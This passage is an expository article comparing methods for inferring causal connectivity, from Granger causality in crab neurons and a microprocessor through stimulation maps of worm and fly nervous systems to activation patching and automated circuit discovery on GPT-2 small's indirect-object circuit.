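The transistors among the 186 that might be called "Donkey Kong transistors" carry out general operations such as addition, which one game presumably needed during start-up and the others did not. Each lesion shows that a game does not start when a particular transistor is stuck on, but we can't infer what a part does from the task that fails without it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if they had also controlled the code that the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation.

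The lesions that changed nothing are hard to interpret too. The transistor may be irrelevant, or it may be one that would have been on anyway whenever it mattered. Because the only outcome measured was whether a game started, the lesions also gave no edges between parts of the chip. Comparing the state of every other transistor with and without the lesion would have given those edges. The simulation would have allowed this comparison, which would have been the most direct check on the Granger map, but Jonas and Kording checked the map against the chip's known design instead.

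### A rhythm that looks like a connection

A much smaller circuit, the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, shows more clearly how a false arrow arises. The ganglion controls the crab's stomach and has 26 neurons, about a third of which produce a rhythm in which three types of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire in turn. Researchers worked out the wiring by recording inside the cells and deleting some of them, so the reference map comes from interventions. PD and LP inhibit each other, as do LP and PY. PD also inhibits PY, but PY has no connection to PD.

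Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, recorded 3 to 10 seconds of the rhythm in each of four crabs. Their regressions used the last 400 milliseconds of activity, about 40% of a cycle. In all four crabs, the analysis produced a ring of arrows from PD to LP, LP to PY and PY back to PD. The first two arrows match real connections, but the third does not.

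The PD neurons belong to a pacemaker that generates its own rhythm. The rhythm is so regular that a PY burst always comes a predictable time before the next PD burst, which makes it useful for predicting that burst. PD's own recent past is less useful, because PD has been silent for most of those 400 milliseconds. A longer window would not have solved the problem. As Kispersky and colleagues explain, once the window contains a whole cycle, each neuron's own past predicts its future so well that adding another neuron's past cannot improve the prediction. The analysis would then lose the real arrows as well as the false one, as happens when Y copies an alternating X.

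To test this explanation, they simulated three neurons with the same wiring but made them fire irregularly. Granger analysis now found four of the five real connections, narrowly missed the fifth, and showed no sign of the false one. They also analysed 84 simulated versions of the crab circuit, none of which had a connection from PY to PD. The average Granger value for that missing connection was 0.22 in the 29 circuits with a proper rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with a distorted one. Values in the real crabs were typically around 0.2, so the size of the value could not have distinguished this false connection from a real one.

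For the connections that did exist, Granger values were unrelated to connection strength. Kispersky and colleagues attribute this to the measure combining the strength of a connection with the excitability of the neuron that receives it. A weak connection to an excitable neuron can have the same effect as a strong connection to a less excitable one.

In their commentary on these results, *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) blame a more general property, the robustness of brain circuits. These circuits have to keep working when parts of them change or fail, so their output does not depend on any single connection. In their example, a network that controls breathing in mammals keeps the same output as neurons are removed, up to a critical number. They expect Granger analysis of such networks to report connections that do not exist.

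The crab results do not establish this. The false arrow disappeared when the neurons fired irregularly, even though the wiring had not changed, so the regular rhythm is enough to explain it. Robustness is a better explanation for why Granger causality was unrelated to connection strength, because circuits with very different connection strengths can produce much the same rhythm. Robustness is also a problem for lesion studies, since removing a neuron that others can replace changes nothing.

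### Hidden common inputs

In the crab, an experimenter can record every type of cell that matters to the rhythm. In a mammal, most of the relevant neurons go unrecorded, and Mehler and Kording argue that this makes it impossible to infer causes from activity. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B. The recording would be the same if a hidden neuron that fires in step with A drove B instead, so no statistic can be used to distinguish the two cases.

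This would matter little if hidden inputs were rare or weak, but Mehler and Kording see no reason to think so. An experimenter records perhaps a few hundred neurons, each of which receives input from many others, and nothing suggests that the recorded ones are the most important. To make the point exact, they use a linear model. Let x be the list of activities of all N neurons, and let the matrix A hold the true influences between them:

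x(t) = A x(t−1) + noise

The experimenter sees only K signals, y(t) = M x(t), where each signal is one neuron or a sum of many. The correlations between these signals at one moment and the next are

R = M A V Mᵀ

where V holds the covariances among all N neurons at a single moment. R contains K² numbers and A contains N². With 100 signals from a network of 1,000 neurons, that makes 10,000 equations for a million unknowns. More subjects or longer recordings make R more precise but add no equations. And because V is part of the product, correlations among unrecorded neurons also affect R.

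A hidden input can reverse the sign of an effect, as in the earlier example of a brain that alternates between two states. Suppose every two extra spikes in A cause one extra spike in B. In the first state, B fires 1 spike when A fires 8, and 2 when A fires 10. In the second, B fires 8 spikes when A fires 1, and 9 when A fires 3. A line fitted to all four points has a slope of about −0.9, although A's true effect is +0.5. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

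Pearl described two conditions under which observation can reveal an effect. The back-door condition requires recording enough variables to block every path by which a common cause could link A and B, without including anything that A affects. Recording everything that drives A would satisfy it. The front-door condition allows the common causes of A and B to stay hidden, but requires recording everything through which A affects B, and these intermediaries must not share hidden causes with A or B. The analyst then estimates A's effect on the intermediaries and theirs on B, and combines the two. Mehler and Kording expect that meeting either condition would require recording millions of neurons for typical questions in neuroscience. They cite a simulation in which hiding 20% of the neurons lowered the accuracy of the inferred network from 100% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

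Mehler and Kording argue that working with averages does not avoid the problem. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature without following each molecule, but a neuron, unlike a molecule, interacts with a largely fixed set of partners, so it matters which neurons are active and not just how many. They allow an exception for very fast recordings of sparsely connected neurons, because if neuron B responds to neuron A before a signal could have travelled by any indirect route, the link must be direct.

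In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) examined models that explain a neuron's activity by its response to a stimulus (tuning) and by the activity of other recorded neurons (coupling). In recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and the auditory cortex and hippocampus of rats, they found that common methods typically overestimate coupling and underestimate tuning. When neurons share a hidden input, their activity rises and falls together, which inflates the estimated coupling.

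They derive a formula for the error in the simplest case, a single neuron y "coupled" to its own previous activity:

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + x(t) + z(t) + noise

Suppose the stimulus x, the hidden input z and the noise each have variance 1, and x and z each have a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next. An ordinary regression without z then gives a coupling of 0.625 instead of 0.5 and a tuning of 0.92 instead of 1, however long the recording is.

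Adding a hidden variable to the model does not by itself correct this, because infinitely many combinations of coupling, tuning and hidden input fit the data equally well. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears if most of the couplings and tunings are exactly zero, the analyst knows which ones, and the hidden input has few dimensions. They also judge the overall effect of unrecorded neurons in real recordings to be modest, which contradicts Mehler and Kording. But their method assumes sparse coupling and a simple hidden input, and nobody knows the true couplings in those recordings.

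### What the measures are supposed to show

Some of the dispute is about what Granger causality is for. *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018) responds to a critique by Stokes and Purdon, who argued that Granger estimates can be badly biased or unstable and do not reveal a system's mechanism.

The first complaint applies when an analyst fits two separate regressions, one with X's past (the full regression) and one without it (the reduced regression). Even if the full regression needs only a few past steps, the reduced one generally needs infinitely many, and cutting it short distorts the comparison. Barnett and colleagues convincingly reply that existing methods avoid this by fitting only the full model and deriving the reduced one from it. They applied such a method to 10,000 simulated recordings of Stokes and Purdon's example, and the exaggerated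 bias and variance disappeared.

The second complaint includes the observation that a Granger value does not depend on the internal dynamics of the receiving signal. A simple case shows what this means:

Y(t) = a Y(t−1) + X(t−1) + noise

If X and the noise are random with variance 1, the Granger value from X to Y is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 whatever a is. But an intervention that keeps X one unit higher eventually raises Y by 1/(1−a), which is 1 unit when a is 0 and 10 units when a is 0.9. The receiving neuron did matter in the crab models, but those neurons are far from linear. Barnett and colleagues do not see the Granger value's insensitivity to a as a defect. Like Friston and colleagues, they class Granger causality as directed functional connectivity and leave the mechanism to effective-connectivity methods such as dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit models of the circuit.

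Most readers would use a Granger map to predict what happens when part of the system is changed. Under this defence, the measure describes only statistical dependence, so an arrow from X to Y is not by itself a reason to expect that changing X will change Y. Barnett and colleagues also list several open problems, including noise, slow sampling, averaging and influences from outside the recorded set. The last is Mehler and Kording's main objection.

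Barnett and colleagues still describe the measure as "directed information flow", the sort of wording that Mehler and Kording worry leads researchers into further causal claims. Once a map of correlations is called "connectivity", people ask how the brain keeps its connections short, or where to stimulate to control the network. But a brain only has to keep its physical wiring short, and stimulation only works along causal links.

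Reid and colleagues instead propose defining functional connectivity as causal interaction and treating each statistic as imperfect evidence of it. Suppose that regions A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. The most likely explanation is that A and B both drive C. If C drove both of them, or if A influenced B through C, then A and B would normally be correlated too. This pattern of correlations therefore rules out several networks without any intervention.

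Partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two signals after removing what the others explain, gives a false link when two independent signals both drive a third. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let C be their sum plus noise of variance 1. The partial correlation between A and B is −0.5, because for a given value of C, a higher A makes a lower B more likely. With a common cause or a chain, plain correlation gives a false link and partial correlation removes it. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest dropping any link that appears in the partial correlations but not in the plain ones. They admit that this fails when two unconnected regions share a cause and both drive a third region, since both measures then show a link.

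They also concede that unrecorded common causes are the worst case, with few remedies besides stimulating each region directly. Brain imaging may help because it covers the whole brain. But each imaging signal sums the activity of many neurons, and Mehler and Kording's equation treats such sums like missing neurons.

### Tests on simulated brains

Simulations with known wiring show that how well a method works depends heavily on the type of signal. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. *NetSim*, from the FMRIB Analysis Group at Oxford, compared many methods on 28 sets of simulated fMRI data. Partial correlation and a few related methods were good at detecting which regions were connected, but finding the direction of a connection was harder. Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, did very poorly. This is unsurprising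 because signals pass between regions much faster than the blood responds, and the blood can respond more slowly in one region than in another. The most damaging error was drawing region boundaries in the wrong places, so that each signal mixed the activity of different functional areas.

Granger causality does much better on simulated electrical signals. In *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026) simulated seven connected brain regions, each with its own rhythm, and tested all 42 possible connections in 20 runs. Conditional Granger analysis, corrected for the number of tests, found the real connections in almost every run and reported a few false ones. Pairwise analysis, which tests two signals at a time, reported a great many false ones. When one region drove two unconnected regions, the pairwise version reported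 a false link between those two once the drive reached a strength of 40 on the model's scale, while the conditional version did so only once it reached 100.

The recording included every region, which favours Granger causality, but the Granger values still did not reliably reflect the strength of a connection. They were too high for inhibitory connections compared with excitatory ones. When Pelle and colleagues drove a region so strongly that its activity stayed near its maximum, the connection was intact but the Granger value from that region fell to zero, as it would for any signal that hardly varies.

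### When every unit is recorded

Artificial networks, and perhaps some very small animals, allow a complete recording. In Mehler and Kording's model, the signals are then the neurons themselves, so M drops out and the equation becomes R = A V. Multiplying by the inverse of V gives

A = R V⁻¹

All the influences can now be inferred from the recording alone. The objection about unrecorded neurons no longer applies, and the analyst can meet the back-door condition by conditioning on everything that drives a given neuron. The recording must also include any outside input, such as a stimulus or a prompt.

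Recording speed remains a limitation, because an indirect influence will look direct if activity can pass through several neurons between two measurements. The formula also requires V to have an inverse, which it lacks when one neuron's activity is an exact linear combination of the others'. Independent noise in each neuron prevents this, but it can happen in a network without noise. For example, if X alternates between two opposite values and Y copies it one time step later, Y is always the opposite of X, and infinitely many matrices A fit the recording perfectly.

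The analyst's model must also match the network, but it never exactly matches a real system. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes a test of this by Das and Fiete. They simulated a ring of neurons, kept the pattern of connections fixed and gradually strengthened them all. When the connections were strong, the ring produced activity patterns in which unconnected neurons were highly correlated. A wide range of methods then inferred connections between these neurons, even with unlimited data from every cell.

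According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), the error occurs when the statistical model differs from the process that generated the data. This can happen even when the recording is complete. Suppose Z drives both X and Y, each of which equals Z + Z² plus independent noise, where Z is Gaussian with variance 1 and each noise term has variance 2. An analyst who records Z perfectly but assumes its effect is linear will remove the Z term from both signals and leave the Z² term. The remaining signals have a correlation of 0.5, so the analyst will report a false link between X and Y, and more data will make that link look more certain.

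Strong recurrence may well be normal in brains. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports that a network model had to be strongly recurrent to reproduce how recorded neurons vary together, although its measure of recurrence may differ from Das and Fiete's.

Das and Fiete suggest briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and recording straight afterwards, while its activity is still far from the usual patterns. They write that with enough of this data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods give on ordinary recordings. The suppression is an intervention, but a single input acts on the whole network, so the experimenter doesn't need a separate experiment for each neuron.

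## A worm whose neurons were stimulated one at a time

The closest thing to a full intervention map of a nervous system comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Every worm has the same named neurons, so an experimenter can find the same neuron in another animal. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mapped how neurons in the worm's head influence each other by activating them one at a time and recording how the others responded.

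### One neuron every 30 seconds

Randi and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons all carry a protein that activates the cell when light hits it, a calcium indicator that glows more brightly when the cell is active, and coloured labels that identify the cell. They held each worm still, but awake, under a microscope that recorded the whole head twice a second throughout. Every 30 seconds, software picked a neuron, usually at random, and aimed a half-second laser pulse about the width of one cell at it. The pulses did not depend on what the worm's brain was doing, so a hidden common cause could not produce false edges as it does in a passive recording.

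Data from 113 worms cover 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Some pairs have a single trial and others as many as 59. A trial counted only if the targeted neuron itself responded.

Randi and colleagues then applied two statistical tests to the pairs. The first compared a neuron's activity after the pulses with its activity in control recordings without stimulation, using both the size of the calcium signal and its curvature over time. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the accepted connections would have appeared without stimulation. The test accepted 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%), so perhaps 65 of those are false.

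The second test looks for positive evidence of no effect. A pair passes if its responses are reliably within 1.2 standard deviations of the controls. A large fraction of pairs pass neither test and remain undecided. Treating them as unconnected would be a mistake, because a weak influence or too few trials can also produce a non-significant result.

### Direct wires and total effects

Stimulating one neuron reveals its total effect on another, which combines its direct effect with its effects through other neurons, and these can cancel. Suppose one unit of activity in neuron A directly raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.25, and one unit in B lowers C by 0.5. The total effect of A on C is then 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, even though A connects directly to C.

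In a linear network whose activity dies away, the total effects T follow from the matrix of direct effects W:

T = W + W² + W³ + …

Each further term adds the paths that are one step longer. W can in principle be recovered from T, but Randi and colleagues expect that this would require a clearer signal than theirs, and a third of the pairs are missing. They instead used the wiring diagram to estimate how far signals travel. For pairs of neurons that passed the first test, the shortest wired path averaged 2.1 steps, so many of the responses were probably indirect.

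The researchers also simulated the wiring to predict total effects, which made the comparison fair because a synapse count describes only the direct path. In the simulation, the strength of each connection came from the number of synapses, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) came from gene expression.

### How well each map predicts the others

The wiring gives some indication of influence. Directly wired pairs were the most likely to respond, and the likelihood fell as the wired path grew longer. Pairs with a large simulated response also tended to have a larger measured response. But many directly wired pairs passed the test for *no* effect. This may be partly because Randi and colleagues counted a pair as wired if even one synapse appeared in any of four reconstructed worms.

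The simulation did worse at predicting the sizes of the responses than assuming the average response everywhere (R² below 0). Fitting the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

The third map shows correlations in spontaneous activity. The atlas worms did little unless stimulated, so for this map Randi and colleagues recorded different worms, which lacked the light-sensitive protein, under light seven times as bright. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a 2021 comparison had already found no correlation between wiring and recorded activity, and an independent team replicated the result a year later.

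The simulation based on wiring predicted the correlations somewhat better than synapse counts did, and the measured responses predicted them best. For the last prediction, Randi and colleagues simulated activating one neuron at a time, used the measured responses to calculate how the others would respond, and averaged the resulting correlations. The agreement was much better when they did this for six particular neurons than for all of them, but they chose those six to give the best agreement, so selection may explain part of the improvement.

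This ranking shows that a map of influence helps to predict correlations. Anyone with only a recording has to infer influence from correlations, which is harder, especially if a few neurons drive much of the spontaneous activity.

### Signals outside the synapses

The wiring did not predict the responses well, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons do not touch. Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, which neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein needed to release the packets. A smaller proportion of pairs responded in the mutants, and the responses matched the wiring better, though still poorly.

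The neuron RID gives the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three neuron types, URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms, all three responded strongly. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent. The shortest wired paths from RID to these cells take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four reconstructed worms, but all three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces.

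A search of the whole dataset found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but passed the test for no effect in the mutants. This probably undercounts the pairs that communicate outside synapses, since a pair that also communicates through synapses would not qualify. The mutation blocks one kind of path and leaves the others open, much as a researcher can hold part of a language model fixed during activation patching. But the mutation is a cruder intervention, because the worm grows up without the protein and its other connections may adjust.

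A structural map can therefore fail as a causal map, because it can include connections with no measurable effect and omit real influences that travel through channels the mapmaker did not trace. A transformer's weights include every path through the network, so they don't omit influences this way, but they can still include connections with no measurable effect.

### Fitting wiring and activity together

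A later model from the same laboratory made much better use of the wiring. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a linear model with noise in which one neuron can directly affect another only if the connectome has a synapse between them. The model learns the strengths of these effects from the stimulation data. In worms not used for fitting, its predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. It accounted for responses between neurons with no direct synapse by passing signals through intermediate neurons. Shuffling the wiring made the model much worse, and allowing connections beyond the connectome did not improve it.

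The model needed interventions to learn how strong each connection was, so the wiring alone was still not sufficient. Its score is also relative to how reproducible the responses are. Because responses varied considerably between trials and animals, reaching 92% of that ceiling may still leave much of the variation in individual responses unexplained.

The result also doesn't rule out signalling outside synapses. A few dozen pairs of neurons that signal this way would have little effect on an average over thousands of pairs, and the model may attribute some of their influence to indirect paths through synapses. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that such signalling may matter a great deal for an individual connection even if it accounts for little of the total.

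Comparing larger groups of neurons does not make the maps agree much better. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, sorted the head neurons into communities with similar patterns of connection. They found 20 communities in the wiring and six in the measured signalling. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the overlap expected by chance, the two groupings scored 0.105. Forcing both maps to have the same number of communities lowered the score to 0.014 or less.

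The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a community in both maps. The pharynx has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

The most connected neurons also differed. The correlation between a neuron's numbers of wired and measured connections was only 0.22. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements, because neurons with more trials tended to have more detected connections (correlation 0.71). Dvali and colleagues found that the main hubs had more connections than this bias could explain, and their results held when they changed the thresholds for counting a connection.

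Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, simulated the connectome under stimulation and derived communities of neurons from the resulting correlations. Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells, largely determined which neurons grouped together. Since the simulation contains only wired connections, it cannot show whether the wiring predicts the communities in a living worm.

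Morrison and Young (2025) combined the wiring with passive recordings in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*. They modelled 15 neurons that control forward and backward movement, with 112 others as inputs. They took the connections from the connectome and estimated the strengths and signs of the synapses by regression on 22 recordings. The model switches between forward and backward activity much as real worms do. But its fitted strengths are weak evidence of influence, because the model omits the many connections from the 15 neurons back to the inputs. If one of the 15 drives an input neuron, the regression may attribute their correlation to influence in the opposite direction.

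### Random stimulation as an instrument in the fly

The fruit fly's brain has more than 100,000 neurons, and so over 10 billion ordered pairs of neurons, too many to test by stimulating one neuron at a time as in the worm. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the fly's "effectome", the direct effect of every neuron on every other, from experiments that each record only some of the neurons.

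The method treats a randomly flickering laser as an instrumental variable. An instrument has to change the suspected cause, be independent of everything else that affects the outcome, and affect the outcome only through that cause. The laser meets the second condition because it flickers at random. It meets the third if it activates only the intended neuron.

Suppose that a laser signal L drives neuron X, that X affects neuron Y with a strength of 0.5, and that an unrecorded neuron Z drives both:

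X = L + Z + noise

Y = 0.5 X + Z + noise

Let L, Z and each noise term be independent with variance 1. An ordinary regression of Y on X divides their covariance by the variance of X, which gives 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.83. This is too high because Z raises both neurons together. The instrumental estimate uses only the variation that comes from the laser:

covariance of Y and L / covariance of X and L = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

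Z drops out because it is unrelated to the flicker. The analyst does not have to record Z, or even know that it exists.

When several neurons are each driven by their own laser signal, the two covariances become matrices, and the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. To isolate direct effects, Pospisil and colleagues measure Y one time step after X, before a signal from X can reach Y through a third neuron. In their simulations, a step is one millisecond. An experiment would therefore have to record voltage about as fast as neurons interact, which is far faster than the two images per second used in the worm.

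The remaining problem is the amount of data. Only about 0.01% of pairs in the fly brain share a synapse, so nearly all the true effects should be zero, but noise makes nearly all the estimates differ from zero. Pospisil and colleagues reduce this error by using the connectome as a prior, an initial guess that the data can override. For a single connection, the combined estimate is

(S × b + k × μ) / (S + k)

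Here b is the estimate from the laser data, and μ is the guess based on the number and sign of the synapses. S grows with the amount of data, and k grows with the analyst's trust in the guess. For an unwired pair, μ is 0 and k is large. If b is 0.3 and k is 900, the combined estimate is only 0.03 when S is 100, but 0.27 when S is 8,100. A real influence that doesn't travel through synapses, like RID's in the worm, would therefore look negligible until there was a lot of data.

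In simulations of the whole fly brain, the prior reduced the error by at least a factor of ten. These tests favoured the method because the simulated brains had no effects between unwired neurons. Pospisil and colleagues had not tried the method on a living fly, and they note that nobody had yet combined all the necessary techniques in one fly. They suggest starting with small circuits that the connectome predicts will dominate the brain's activity. For the ten most dominant patterns of activity, about 50 neurons account for most of each pattern. A more recent review, *Connectomes*, still describes manipulating individual synapses at scale in living animals as an aspiration.

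### Limits of stimulation

Stimulation results depend on the strength of the pulse. If a neuron responds only above some threshold, a weak pulse upstream will show no influence and a strong one will show a large one. Pospisil and colleagues recommend the weakest workable pulses because their method then estimates the effect of a small change to the brain's current state, whereas estimates from stronger pulses average over several states. But the effects of weak pulses are harder to detect. Randi and colleagues chose pulses that produced calcium signals about as large as those that odours evoke, so the responses in their atlas could plausibly occur in normal activity.

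The results also depend on the state of the animal. Inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active, so the atlas's figure of 11% inhibitory connections is probably too low. The worms were immobilised, and even when free to move, this strain crawls at less than a quarter of the normal speed. For many pairs of neurons, the response varied from trial to trial and sometimes changed sign. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that maps averaged over trials cannot explain how a worm's behaviour changes over seconds to minutes, since worms can learn within a single minute-long trial.

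Stimulating one neuron at a time also misses the joint effects of several neurons. Even if only two are stimulated at a time, there are 17,578 pairs to test among the 188 neurons in the worm's head.

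## Activation patching on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit

The best-known map made by intervening on a language model shows how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the attention heads that produce this answer. Other researchers have since used the map to judge automatic mapping methods, but any such map depends on what the experimenter changes and what they replace it with.

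### Three runs and a score

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". At 0 the names are equally likely, and each unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

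*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as a comparison of three runs. The clean run processes the original prompt, whose answer is "Mary", and saves the activations. The corrupted run processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation, for example the output of one head, with its value from the clean run, and everything downstream is computed as usual. If the prediction shifts back towards "Mary", that head's output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

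To compare heads, researchers put the result on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean one:

score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 in the clean run and −3.6 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises it from −3.6 to −1.8. The score is 1.8 / 7.2 = 0.25, so patching this head alone restores a quarter of the gap. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

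Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary" because probability can miss heads that make the right answer less likely. If "Mary" already has almost no probability in the corrupted run, patching a head that lowers it further hardly changes it. The logit difference can also miss effects. If a patch lowers the logits of both names equally, the difference stays the same, even if both names become much less likely than some third word.

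### Isolating a single edge

Patching a head gives only its total effect on the output. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure one edge. Suppose the question is whether head A affects where head B looks, which means whether it affects B's query. The procedure is:

1. Run the original prompt and a version with other names, and save every activation from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output taken from the other version and every other head held at its original value. Record the query that B would now compute.
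3. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded query in B, and let everything after B respond.

The drop in logit difference measures how much the edge from A to B's query matters. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from A to B through a third head. The procedure recomputes the MLPs, so a route through an MLP still counts as part of the edge.

Path patching can separate circuits that look identical under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two such circuits. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and amplifies or dampens it. Patching either A or B changes the output in both circuits, but only the second has a direct edge from A to the output.

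### Seven classes of heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logits at the last word, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes by function.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
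| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and signal where |
| Induction | 4 | Send much the same signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
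| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

Patching can also show what information a set of heads passes on. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John" or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching. It fell to 1.77 when the patch reversed only the name signal, to −0.99 when it reversed only the position signal, and to −3.16 when it reversed both. With both reversed, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before. The larger drop from reversing position shows that the heads pass on mostly position information.

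The map also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

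*Interpretability in the Wild* used recorded attention weights as well as interventions. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). A map drawn from attention weights alone would be observational, and here it would have been misleading, because four of the eight backup heads attend to names much as the name movers do but contribute little to the answer while the name movers are working.

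### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ran it with every head outside it disabled. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. This keeps the sentence structure but removes the information that a name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the behaviour. They left the MLPs running throughout. The model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled, so the 26 heads are only the attention part of the mechanism.

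A high score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A simpler version, without backup or negative name movers and with only the clearest heads in the other classes, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should affect both equally. The 26-head circuit passed when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But when a search picked heads one at a time to make the circuit and the model diverge, it found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit still left out relevant components.

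Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in a similar way, by removing all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though path patching had shown that the name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the output. These results are compatible because path patching measures direct effects, while removal measures total effects. After the removal, the backup heads contributed more to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtracted less from it, and one of the negative heads even began to increase it.

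This behaviour, called self-repair, makes ablation understate a part's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that adds 1 unit to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

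### Pruning 32,000 edges automatically

Tracing the circuit by hand took many separate experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in the model and visits the components in order from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge by sending the value from a corrupted prompt along that edge alone. It then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The edge stays out for good if

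divergence after removal − divergence before removal < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the edges removed so far have brought the divergence to 0.20. If removing the next edge raises it to 0.22, the algorithm discards that edge. If removing the one after that would raise it from 0.22 to 0.30, that edge stays. Every test depends on what has already gone, so the order can affect the result.

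Conmy and colleagues first tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and these were enough to do the task. A run with a lower threshold kept 443 of 32,923 edges. It recovered the negative name movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When ACDC optimised the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. These heads lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary", so removing them improves the logit difference, and ACDC removes them.

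It is hard to tell which map is right where they disagree. Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 1,041 edges, largely because they connected every head in one class to every head in the next. They acknowledge that their version probably includes edges that do nothing and omits some that matter.

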